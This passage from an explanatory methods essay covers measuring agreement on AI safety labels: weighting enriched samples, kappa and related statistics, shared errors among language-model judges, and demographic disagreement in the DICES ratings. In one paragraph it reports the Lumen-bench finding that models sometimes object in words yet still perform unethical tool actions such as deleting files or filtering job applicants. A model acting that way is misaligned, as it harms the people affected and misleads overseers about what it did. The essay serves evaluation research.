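To estimate anything about the full 10,000 outputs, the developer has to weight the labels. Each of the 400 screened-in outputs counts once, and each of the 600 sampled from the other 9,600 counts 16 times (9,600 / 600). On average, one of the 600 is unsafe. If a careful final check confirms that output and the 84 unsafe ones in the screened-in group, the estimated total is 84 + 16 = 100, which is the true number.

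That estimate is right only if exactly one unsafe output is among the 600, which happens about 38% of the time. About 36% of the time there are none, and the rest of the time there are two or more. The table shows how a single output changes the estimates for a rater who flagged 76 of the 84 unsafe outputs in the screened-in group.

| Unsafe outputs among the 600 | Estimated total | Share the screen caught | Rater's sensitivity |
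|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 100% | 90% |
| One, which the rater flagged | 100 | 84% | 92% |
| One, which the rater missed | 100 | 84% | 76% |

Finding no unsafe outputs in the sample of 600 doesn't prove that the screen missed none. The 95% interval would still include up to about 59 unsafe outputs among the 9,600. If the sample contained one, the interval would run from 1 to about 89. Even so, this design's estimate of the total number of unsafe outputs is typically off by about 15, compared with 30 for a simple random sample of 1,000.

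If the developer had rated only the 400 screened-in outputs, the results would have looked like the first row of the table. The screen would have appeared to catch every unsafe output, and the data would have contained no labels to show otherwise.

A few heavily weighted labels can dominate real results too. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models carry out unethical workplace requests when they can use tools, for instance to delete files or filter job applicants. An automated judge sorted 16,822 responses into four categories and put 8.57% in the "say-do gap", where a model objects in words but takes the harmful action anyway. One of the researchers then labelled 83 responses, between 13 and 25 from each category, and weighting those labels gave an estimate of 12.89% for the say-do gap.

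The judge classified 86% of all responses as plain compliance, but the researcher checked only 24 of those, so each counted as about 604 responses. The researcher moved two of the 24 to the say-do gap category, and those two account for more than half of the 12.89% estimate, which would have been 5.7% without them. Bonás and colleagues report an interval of 4.89% to 24.08% and explain that rare disagreements can receive large weights.

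Weighting also multiplies false flags. Raters who pass 95% of safe outputs will wrongly flag about 30 of the 600, and these count as 480 unsafe outputs after weighting. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced a more extreme version of this problem when it used a model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses. The prevalence was near one in a thousand, so even a specificity of 99% would produce about ten false cases for every true one. The study therefore corrected for labelling errors only within the reports that its screen had selected, and separately estimated how many cases the screen had missed. The study lead settled disagreements between the two readers but kept their original labels for measuring agreement. A safety study also needs both sets of labels, the final ones to estimate how many outputs are unsafe and the original ones to measure how well the raters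 agree.

How many labels each group should get depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling methods on data that people had already labelled in full, so each estimate could be checked against the right answer. One simple method that did well was to sort outputs into ten groups by an automatic score, have people rate the same share of each group, and weight the groups by size. Giving some groups extra labels sometimes reduced the error further, but it could increase the error when the automatic scores indicated high confidence and people's judgments still varied.

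Their data concern preferences between answers and whether sources support an answer, not rare harms. In the 10,000-output example, rating the same share of each group would leave only 40 of the 1,000 ratings for the screened-in group, too few to study agreement about flags. But the warning about confident scores applies to any screen. If a developer cuts the sample of screened-out outputs from 600 to 100 because the screen seems reliable, each of those 100 outputs will count 96 times.

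Some failures are so rare that the outputs being screened contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. It uses importance sampling, which generates outputs from a second, less safe model and weights them by how likely the original model would be to produce them. The second model has to fail in the same ways as the original, or the sample will miss the original's failures.

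### What carries over to deployment

A kappa computed on an enriched sample applies only to that sample, because kappa falls as unsafe outputs become rarer and enrichment makes them more common. The next table assumes two raters who each flag 90% of unsafe outputs and pass 95% of safe ones, whether or not the sample is enriched.

| Outputs | Unsafe share | Kappa | Positive agreement | Single flags that are correct |
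|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 screened in | 21% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 1,000 rated, without weights | 8.5% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 63% |
| All 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 15% |

A paper that reported the first row's kappa as the reliability of its safety labels would badly mislead readers about how the same raters would do on ordinary traffic.

Weighting can correct for oversampling rare cases. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, compared a clinician's decisions with reference labels on a sample drawn about equally from four groups. Those groups made up 82.1%, 8.2%, 5.8% and 4.0% of the full set of 552 pairs, so the study weighted each pair by its group's true share before calculating observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) gives the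 statistical theory for weighted kappas of this kind, including ways to estimate their variance. When a medical study includes extra patients with the disease, researchers use similar weighting to calculate the share of positive tests that are correct, as in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*.

A weighted kappa can still be very imprecise. In the 10,000-output example, the two raters would agree in flagging only two or three of the 600 outputs, and each of those outputs counts 16 times.

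Sensitivity and specificity are easier to carry over from an enriched sample to deployment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a balanced sample doesn't estimate overall performance in deployment, but can estimate the error rate within each class if it contains enough examples of both. Adding safe outputs to a sample doesn't change the share of unsafe ones that a rater catches. The developer can therefore measure sensitivity and specificity on the enriched sample and put them into the formula for kappa with a base rate of 1%, which gives the 0.13 in the last row.

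This only works if the rates hold steady, which is doubtful because the screen and the raters probably both find blatant harm easiest to spot. The 16 unsafe outputs that the screen missed may therefore be hard for people to spot too. One such example among the 600 is not enough to check this.

Specificity may also differ between the two groups, because safe outputs that look suspicious to a screen may look suspicious to raters too. If raters pass 95% of the suspicious-looking safe outputs but 99% of ordinary ones, kappa across all 10,000 would be about 0.40 instead of 0.13. Nearly all of the 600 outputs are safe, which is enough to measure specificity on ordinary outputs to within about two percentage points.

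Enrichment may also change how raters behave. Someone who knows that a batch consists of suspicious outputs, or notices that every fifth one is unsafe, may expect harm and flag borderline cases that they would otherwise pass. That would raise sensitivity and lower specificity. The same person may start to miss unsafe outputs when they return to ordinary traffic, where 99 outputs in 100 are fine. Mixing the 400 screened-in outputs with the other 600 and not telling raters which is which should help, but about one output in twelve would still be unsafe. Adding the screened-in outputs to the raters' normal work a few at a time would keep the proportion realistic, but the study would take longer.

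### More outputs or more raters?

With 3,000 labels, a study could collect two ratings each for 1,500 outputs, three each for 1,000, or ten each for 300. At a base rate of 1%, those samples would contain 15, 10 and 3 unsafe outputs on average. Ten ratings per output would show fairly precisely how people divide over those three unsafe outputs, but another three unsafe outputs might divide people quite differently.

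Research on this trade-off seems mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how often a repeated evaluation would rank the same systems in the same order. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. A safety study can't rate every output only once, though, because measuring agreement requires multiple ratings of the same output.

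Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion for some measures in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They simulated human ratings based on real data, along with an ideal AI model and a slightly worse one, and checked whether a test could tell the models apart. When they compared average ratings, they needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters.

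The circulating figure of about 1,000 annotations comes from much of the same team. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, reports that around 1,000 total annotations can give highly reproducible results. The primary paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated categorical labels with budgets of 100 to 50,000 annotations and 1 to 500 raters per item. The table gives the smallest budget at which a test could distinguish the two simulated models when 30% noise had distorted the worse one.

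| Data set | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

So 1,000 labels were enough for every data set on at least one measure, but not on every measure. The best way to divide the labels between items and raters also depended on the measure. A researcher who cares only about the majority's verdict should mostly add more items, while one who wants to capture the range of opinion should add more raters.

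The figure does not apply to rare harms. In the two data sets with two labels, the rarer label made up about 49% and 32% of the fitted responses. With 1,000 labels and 120 raters per item, a study covers only about eight outputs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a sample of eight would contain none of them 92% of the time.

The simulations also treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, a strict rater like C is strict about every output, so the labels contain less independent information than their number suggests. Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling whole raters or whole batches of work. For toxic comments, which the same people had rated in batches of 20, the budget needed to compare majority votes rose from 500 labels to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations,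 with 20% noise instead of 30%, 25,000 labels were enough when the analysis ignored who had given each label, but even 50,000 were too few when it took the raters into account.

A bootstrap over outputs has the same limitation, because it resamples the outputs but keeps raters A, B and C fixed. More outputs would narrow its interval without showing whether three other people would label the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, explains more generally that adding items doesn't help if the problem is disagreement among raters.

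With a screen, the developer can assign more raters to some outputs than to others. Two people could rate all 1,000 outputs in the enriched sample, and five more could rate the 400 screened-in ones, where most of the flags will be. The developer should set these numbers before seeing any labels. Calling in a third person only when the first two disagree is a good way to settle an output's final label, but including that person's votes in kappa would give the disputed outputs extra weight and make agreement look worse than it is.

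## Does agreement beyond chance show that the labels are right?

When raters agree more often than chance predicts, they are responding to something in the outputs. It may be real harm, or a surface feature only loosely connected to harm, such as a rude word or a phrase of refusal. It may also be harmless material that they all misjudge, perhaps because the same trainer explained a rule to them wrongly. The table of labels can look the same in each case.

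### Perfect agreement on the wrong outputs

Suppose two raters label 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are unsafe. Both are in a hurry, so they flag every output that contains the word "kill" and pass the rest. The word occurs in 50 outputs, mostly harmless ones about killing weeds or stopping a computer program.

| | Contains "kill" (both flag) | Does not (both pass) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
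| Safe | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is 100%, and positive agreement, kappa and AC1 are all 1. Q across outputs is 1,998 on 999 degrees of freedom, the maximum for two raters and 1,000 outputs. Yet each rater misses 40 of the 50 unsafe outputs, and 40 of each rater's 50 flags are wrong. Their labels are correct for 92% of outputs, which is worse than the 95% they would have achieved by passing every output. Two raters who flagged exactly the 50 unsafe outputs would have the same flag rate and the same values for all these statistics.

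Refusal phrases can cause the opposite mistake. Raters who label any output that begins with an apology as safe will all miss the ones that go on to give dangerous instructions.

A researcher who suspects that a particular word explains the agreement can run the stricter shuffling test, treating outputs with and without the word as two kinds. Here every output with "kill" has both flags, so shuffling changes nothing and p is 1. The word accounts for all of the agreement. The researcher can also reword some outputs without changing their meaning and see whether the flags disappear. Both checks require someone to suspect the word first.

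Language models can share a bias of this kind. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, and compared them with a scale built from the ratings of more than 11,000 people. Their statistical model separates how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater gives a high rating. On the question about violence, the nine models had an alpha of 0.758. But all nine gave high hatefulness ratings more readily than the median person, and even more readily when a comment targeted Muslims. They also used the five possible answers to the violence question inconsistently, so a stronger answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment. The human scale is not the truth, so these results don't prove the models wrong, but the models' alpha did not reveal these patterns.

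### How much a shared error costs

When raters make the same mistakes, their votes provide less information than the same number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

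If the nine models had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). With independent errors, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Nobody could have told those 29 items from the other 290 by looking at the votes alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes this point about vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, which is zero when a panel is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong.

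Kohli converts the correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ is 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The expression in square brackets has the same form as the one that links Q across outputs to kappa, but Kohli's formula uses the correlation between errors rather than between labels. The panel becomes less useful as the correlation between errors rises. A researcher without correct answers can calculate only the correlation between labels, and a higher value makes the agreement look more convincing.

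Kohli's data are not about safety, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, where a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable minority view. But ambiguity does not explain much of the loss, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since errors were correlated almost as strongly across companies (0.39 on average) as within them (about 0.44). Ten human labels were worth more, at four to six votes by a rougher estimate.

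### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Statisticians have long tried to work out how accurate raters are when nobody knows the right labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, trace this work back at least to Dawid and Skene (1979), who used a type of latent-class model. The model assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes and that each rater has a particular sensitivity and specificity. The researcher then finds the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce the observed labels.

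To do this, a computer usually starts by treating the majority label as correct and calculating each rater's sensitivity and specificity against it. It then uses these figures to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and uses those probabilities to recalculate each rater's sensitivity and specificity. It repeats these two steps until the figures barely change.

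With three raters, the unknowns are the base rate and two accuracies for each rater, seven in all. Three raters can label an output in eight ways, and the eight proportions must add up to 1, so the table has seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns. With two raters there are five unknowns and only three independent numbers, which is why two very different explanations fitted the labels of A and B earlier.

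Solving the equations for the running example gives a base rate of 3.8%. A and B each have a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, while C has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. About 39 of the 40 outputs that only C flagged would then be false alarms. Of the 905 outputs that nobody flagged, fewer than one would be unsafe on average.

Like the formula that links kappa to the raters' accuracy, this method assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the truth. That assumption would fail if, for example, 60 more of the outputs were unsafe but politely worded, and A, B and C had all learned to look for hostile language, so none of them flagged any of the 60.

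| | Errors independent | 60 more unsafe outputs that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Sensitivity of A and B | 81% | 31% |
| Sensitivity of C | 80% | 31% |
| Unsafe outputs among the 905 that nobody flagged | Fewer than 1 | About 60 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Both columns reproduce the running example exactly. The latent-class model identifies a group of outputs that raters tend to flag, but it doesn't establish whether that group contains all, some or none of the unsafe outputs. In the "kill" example, the group would be the outputs that contain the word.

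Adding raters helps only partly. With four, the table has 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, so a researcher can test the independence assumption. But if the fourth rater also overlooks the polite outputs, those outputs will look like ordinary safe ones and the test won't detect the error.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if errors may depend on each other in any way, every base rate from 0% to 100% is compatible with every possible table of labels. In their proof, raters use the same mixture of labels on unsafe outputs as on safe ones, so changing the base rate doesn't change the mixture we observe. The result still holds if unsafe outputs must be flagged at least as often as safe ones, because the two rates can be equal. Chen and colleagues consider independent errors unrealistic for language models, which share training data, benchmarks and training methods. Human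 raters share instructions and trainers, and often a culture.

Latent-class models also need raters who flag unsafe outputs more often than safe ones. Otherwise, we could swap the names of the two classes and conclude that 96% of the outputs in the running example are unsafe and the raters miss nearly all of them. Majority voting needs a stronger condition. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies models that judge the same answer repeatedly, and points out that a majority of verdicts is reliable only if the model is right more often than not about both correct and wrong answers. One small model accepted 88% of correct answers but also 79% of wrong ones. Its verdicts contained a little information, but a majority vote over many of them would have accepted most of the wrong answers.

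When Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene method to the nine models, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. On another data set, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, about a tenth of the way to what independent judges would have achieved. The method gives more weight to raters who agree with the others, including those who agree because they share an error.

Chen and colleagues recommend using outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose a test on outputs with known answers showed that A, B and C on average catch at least 60% of unsafe outputs and pass at least 97% of safe ones. With a flag rate of 5%, the base rate can be at most 0.05 / 0.60, or 8.3%. At most 3% of the labels on safe outputs are false flags, so the base rate must be at least (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.97, or 2.1%. This range is much less precise than the single figure of 3.8%, but it holds however the raters' errors are related. It does require the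 raters to be at least this accurate on the outputs under study. If the test set contained no polite unsafe outputs, the range could wrongly exclude the 9.8% in the table.

### Whose judgment the labels represent

The cases so far have had a right answer that the raters could miss. On some safety questions, though, people disagree because they have different ideas of what is unsafe, and a panel may agree because its members are similar.

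The best-known data on this are in DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part of it, they recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity, and had each of them rate the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104, though some later papers use a version with 112. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

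Agreement on these conversations was low, with an alpha of 0.20 in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models can replace human annotators. A third of the ratings were "unsafe", so this alpha would mean that a second rater agreed with an "unsafe" rating roughly 46% of the time.

Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching makes the difference easy to understand, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 40 comparisons, and this example was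 chosen from 350 conversations.

Their analysis of all the ratings, which also covers raters in India and another 990 conversations, found no clear effect of gender alone, or of race or ethnicity alone once other characteristics were held constant. Differences were clearer for combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. By the model's estimate, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men or White women to report a problem.

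*A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares agreement within each group of raters with agreement between that group and everyone else.

| Group | Raters | Average share choosing the group's most common label | Alpha within the group | Alpha with everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 83.5% | 0.218 | 0.173 |
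| White women | 16 | 70.2% | 0.114 | 0.152 |
| Black women | 16 | 71.8% | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Latina women | 12 | 74.5% | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| Asian women | 9 | 63.3% | 0.073 | 0.134 |

White men seem by far the most united group in the third column, but not in the fourth. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", and a preference for one label raises raw agreement. A company that chose its panel by percent agreement would favour people like them. When each group voted on a verdict, agreement between the White men and everybody else had an alpha of only 0.446, compared with 0.80 between men and women. The group's small size explains part of this, since two other groups of nine scored 0.54 and 0.56. Still, a panel can look unusually consistent while representing most people's judgments worse than other panels do.

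The group differences in the table are also modest. Even among White men, alpha is only 0.045 higher within the group than with outsiders. White women agreed more with outsiders than with other White women, and Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with other Asian women, so it makes little sense to speak of either group's view. Age and gender alone made no significant difference to any of these measures.

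*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) measured how closely each person's ratings matched those of GPT-4. This agreement often varied as much within a demographic group as across all the raters, so recruiting one person from each group would not capture the range of opinion. The study had too little data to show whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others.

Group differences still matter when a model replaces people. Omar and colleagues replaced one human label on each conversation with a model's and tested whether agreement fell by more than a small margin. Four models passed when raters were drawn from the whole pool, but only one passed in every group when 13 demographic groups were tested separately. The other three failed among Latino raters. Omar and colleagues note that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators.

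### Outputs with more than one reasonable label

A single rater may also think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers when asked whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, but most studies require one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied what this requirement hides.

Two comments can each receive five yeses and five noes for different reasons. Five people may be sure that the first comment is toxic and five sure that it isn't, while all ten think that either answer would do for the second and pick one at random. The labels and every agreement statistic are identical, though a platform might treat the two comments very differently. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick one answer, their choices cannot show which answers they find reasonable unless they are told how to answer when both fit,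 for instance by choosing an added "maybe" option.

They then examined whether this affects the choice of an automated judge. Eight language models rated outputs on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times when allowed only one answer and ten times when allowed to select every reasonable answer. The models differed widely in how they chose a single answer when more than one was reasonable. On one fluency task, a model that had picked the negative answer had an estimated 10% to 53% chance, depending on the model, of also accepting the positive one when allowed to select both.

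The human ratings in these data sets were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled which answers people would have selected if allowed more than one. They varied this assumption over the range they had seen in the models. They scored each judge on whether it would lead a platform to remove the same outputs as the human ratings would.

In the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of the eight judges by agreement with the answers people gave when forced to pick one, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed several reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. Across all 11 tasks, when people seldom found both answers reasonable, the best measure based on forced answers did nearly as well as the multiple-answer measure, but selecting judges by measures such as kappa still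 gave worse results.

Because the human ratings come from a model, this shows how far a ranking could be wrong but not how often that happens in practice. The model also assumes that people resolve their doubts in the same way on every item in a task, which is unlikely. Researchers may not need to collect many real answers of both kinds, since about 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct most of the error in the simulations.

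### When disagreement is a mistake

The case for treating disagreement as information is weakest where a written policy defines "unsafe". If the policy forbids giving a drug dose without a warning, a rater who passes such an output has made an error, whatever their background. Omar and colleagues observe that people usually collect labels to train or evaluate a model, which requires one target per item, so the signal annotators share matters more than their differences. Even Guerdan and colleagues recommend first writing instructions that tell raters how to resolve doubtful cases, and collecting multiple answers only where that is impossible.

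Clearer instructions would probably remove some of the disagreement over DICES. Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most people rated unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. People seem to have thought that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice, while GPT-4 seems to have rated it as acceptable. One sentence in a policy could settle whether it is allowed, and a rater who then ignored that sentence would be wrong.

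Training raters to agree is right when there is a policy to apply. A trainer can show them worked examples, discuss the cases they disagreed on and rewrite any rule that careful readers still interpret in two ways. But kappa will rise even if the trainer has misunderstood the policy and taught the raters the same mistake. To check for this, the people who wrote the policy need to label a separate set of outputs that the trainer has not discussed with the raters, and compare their labels with the raters' labels.

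Trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines as part of their job, also labelled the 350 conversations in DICES. Aroyo and colleagues report that the expert label differed from the majority label of a hundred crowd raters on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. In that 30%, about 105 conversations, the crowd missed violations if the purpose was to enforce the experts' policy, but the experts were too strict if the purpose was to learn what the public considers unsafe.

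A study's purpose also affects which raters it should exclude. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by finding people who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected their answers by hand before removing anyone. When raters apply a clear policy, frequent disagreement is a good reason to suspect carelessness, but in a study of differing opinions it may also single out the people whose views the researchers set out to record. Suspiciously fast work, another of their warning signs, is safer grounds for exclusion because it does not depend on other raters' answers.

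## Which statistics should be reported, and how should they be read together?

No single statistic can show whether a set of safety labels is good enough to use. Q across raters doesn't measure agreement, Q across outputs doesn't measure its size, and kappa combines every kind of disagreement into one number. They are more useful together, provided the researcher decides what to report before seeing the results. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient in advance, because someone who has already seen kappa, PABAK and AC1 can pick the most flattering one. In the running example, that choice could raise the reported value from 0.474 to 0.945.

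### Four steps on the running example

The researcher should start by publishing the full table of label patterns and each rater's flag rate. Three raters and two labels produce only eight patterns, and readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer from the pattern counts. Raters A and B each flag 4% of outputs, and C flags 7%.

The second step is to test whether chance could explain the difference in flag rates. Q across raters is 24 on 2 degrees of freedom (p is about 0.000006), and pairwise tests show that the difference comes from rater C. Before calculating kappa, Landis and Koch likewise tested whether their two neurologists used the four diagnoses equally often, and found that they did not. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, and the New Orleans neurologist in only 44. Kappa would not have revealed this difference, because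 kappa-type measures do not separate a systematic difference between raters from random error (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

The next result to report is the shuffling test of Q across outputs, which is used to rule out random flagging. The raters' flags match 75 times, compared with about 7 times when the labels are shuffled (p is about 0.0001).

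The last step is to measure how much the raters agree, using positive agreement, negative agreement and one kappa-type coefficient with its interval. Since rater C flags at a different rate from the other raters, the table gives the results with and without C.

| | A, B and C | A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Negative agreement | 0.97 | 0.98 |
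| Kappa (95% interval) | 0.47 (0.37 to 0.58) | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.74) |
| AC1, as an optional extra | 0.945 | 0.968 |

C flags more outputs than A or B does, but misses no more of A's flags than B does. B and C each repeated 25 of A's 40 flags. Among the outputs that A passed, C flagged 45 and B flagged 15. A researcher who calculated only the three-rater kappa of 0.47 might have concluded that all three raters were equally careless.

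C is also only part of the problem, because when A or B flags an output, the other passes it 37.5% of the time. This disagreement has little effect on AC1, which also barely changes when C's ratings are excluded.

*Same question, different history* (2026) provides a real example of raters like A and B. Two language models labelled 62,096 AI responses for "erasure", as opposed to acknowledgment. They agreed on 97% of responses, and kappa was 0.60. The paper calls this kappa "deflated" because only about 5% of responses showed erasure. But positive agreement works out at about 0.62, so when one model reported erasure, the other disagreed about 38% of the time. Sampling error can't explain that much disagreement across so many responses.

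If the outputs cover different topics or kinds of harm, the researcher should repeat the last step for each. Mathet and Widlöcher (2016), in *Évaluation des annotations*, give the example of a two-page text where annotators agree 90% of the time on each page. Kappa is 0.80 on the first page, where two labels are equally common, but 0.44 on the second, where one label makes up 90% of the total. The pooled kappa of 0.76 hides the low kappa on the second page.

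Averaging over harm categories causes a similar problem. Menzner and Leidner show that a combined coefficient is a weighted average of the categories' separate coefficients, with weights that depend on the chance term. With the chance term of Fleiss's kappa, a category that raters apply to 1% of outputs gets about one-sixteenth of the weight of one they apply to 20%. With AC1, the rarer category gets about 1.4 times the weight of the more common one. A developer who cares most about a rare harm, such as help with weapons, therefore needs to see the figures for that category separately.

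### When to set a rater aside

The better agreement figures for A and B do not by themselves justify discarding C's labels. Removing the rater who agrees least with the others can never lower average pairwise agreement, even if that rater is the only one who is right.

If a researcher has many raters and reports only the pair that agrees most, there can appear to be real agreement even when everyone flags at random. If ten raters each flag 10 of 200 outputs at random, at least one of the 45 pairs will almost always share two or more flags, for a kappa of at least 0.16. About a third of the time, some pair will share at least three, for a kappa of at least 0.26.

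Excluding C is legitimate if C misread an instruction. Suppose the guidelines said to flag directions for making a weapon, and C flagged every output that mentioned a weapon. To check, the person who wrote the guidelines could read the 40 outputs that only C flagged, mixed with other outputs. This person shouldn't know who flagged what. If nearly all 40 are acceptable and only mention weapons, the researcher has a reason to exclude C that doesn't depend on the agreement figures. If many of the 40 break the rules, A and B missed them, and removing C would make the labels worse.

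Even if C misread the instruction, it is usually better to explain it and collect new labels from C than to lose a rater. C should relabel all the outputs or label a fresh sample, not just recheck the 40 outputs that only C flagged. If C withdrew all 40 of those flags, positive agreement among the three raters would rise from 0.50 to 0.68, above the 0.625 between A and B, whose labels nobody corrected. C's other mistakes would remain, and C's flag rate would drop to 3%, below A's and B's.

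Raters sometimes disagree because their definitions differ. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) checked an automated judge against a human coder on 100 chatbot replies. One of the coder's fields covered both asking what was stopping the user from seeking help and addressing a presumed obstacle, but the judge's field covered only asking. The study split the coder's field and compared only the part about asking, which was reasonable because the original fields covered different things.

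Rewriting the instructions can also raise agreement legitimately. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders labelled a shared set of 30 items, and several categories failed the study's reliability test, one with a kappa of 0.255. After the researchers amended the instructions, every category passed. This shows that these two coders can apply the new instructions. A third person who took no part in the revision would better test whether the instructions are clear to anyone else.

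A researcher who excludes a rater for any reason should publish the results with and without that rater, along with the evidence for the exclusion.

### How to read the statistics together

Some combinations of results look contradictory but have a simple explanation.

| Result | Likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| High percent agreement, kappa near 0, both raters flag | No sign that they flag the same outputs | Count the flags, then test the raters on outputs known to be unsafe |
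| High percent agreement, kappa exactly 0, one rater never flags | Kappa had to be 0, whatever the other rater did | Test the silent rater on outputs known to be unsafe |
| 100% agreement, no flags, kappa undefined | No evidence about agreement on flags | Collect a sample with more unsafe outputs |
| Significant Q across outputs, low kappa | Raters respond to something, but single labels are noisy | Combine several raters' labels or improve the instructions |
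| Significant Q across raters, high positive agreement | Raters flag mostly the same outputs, but one is stricter | Clarify where the line is |
| Non-significant Q across raters, low positive agreement | No sign of different flag rates, but raters flag different outputs | Read the outputs in dispute |
| High AC1, low positive agreement | Raters agree mainly about passes | Draw no conclusion about individual flags |
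| High kappa with a wide interval | Too few flags to tell | Collect more flagged outputs |
| Every coefficient high, but raters miss outputs known to be unsafe | Raters share a mistake | Correct the instructions or the training |

Published papers sometimes confuse the second and third rows. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, one on which raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and one on which they agreed about all 14. The second kappa must be wrong, because complete agreement makes kappa either 1 or undefined. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against the opposite mistake of treating an undefined kappa as perfect agreement.

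Very rare flags can produce several of these results at once. Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, had three language models code people's written answers, then repeated the coding to check its consistency. For one code, the two rounds agreed on 98.7% of 150 answers, AC1 was 0.99 and kappa was 0.49. These figures fit one answer that received the code in both rounds and two that received it in only one. Positive agreement is then 0.50, with an exact 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.95. With only three coded answers, neither AC1 nor kappa is very informative. Weatherhead and colleagues report only counts for this code by itself, but it passed their threshold of 90% agreement and seems to be part of a combined outcome that they use to test a hypothesis.

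### Choosing a threshold by use

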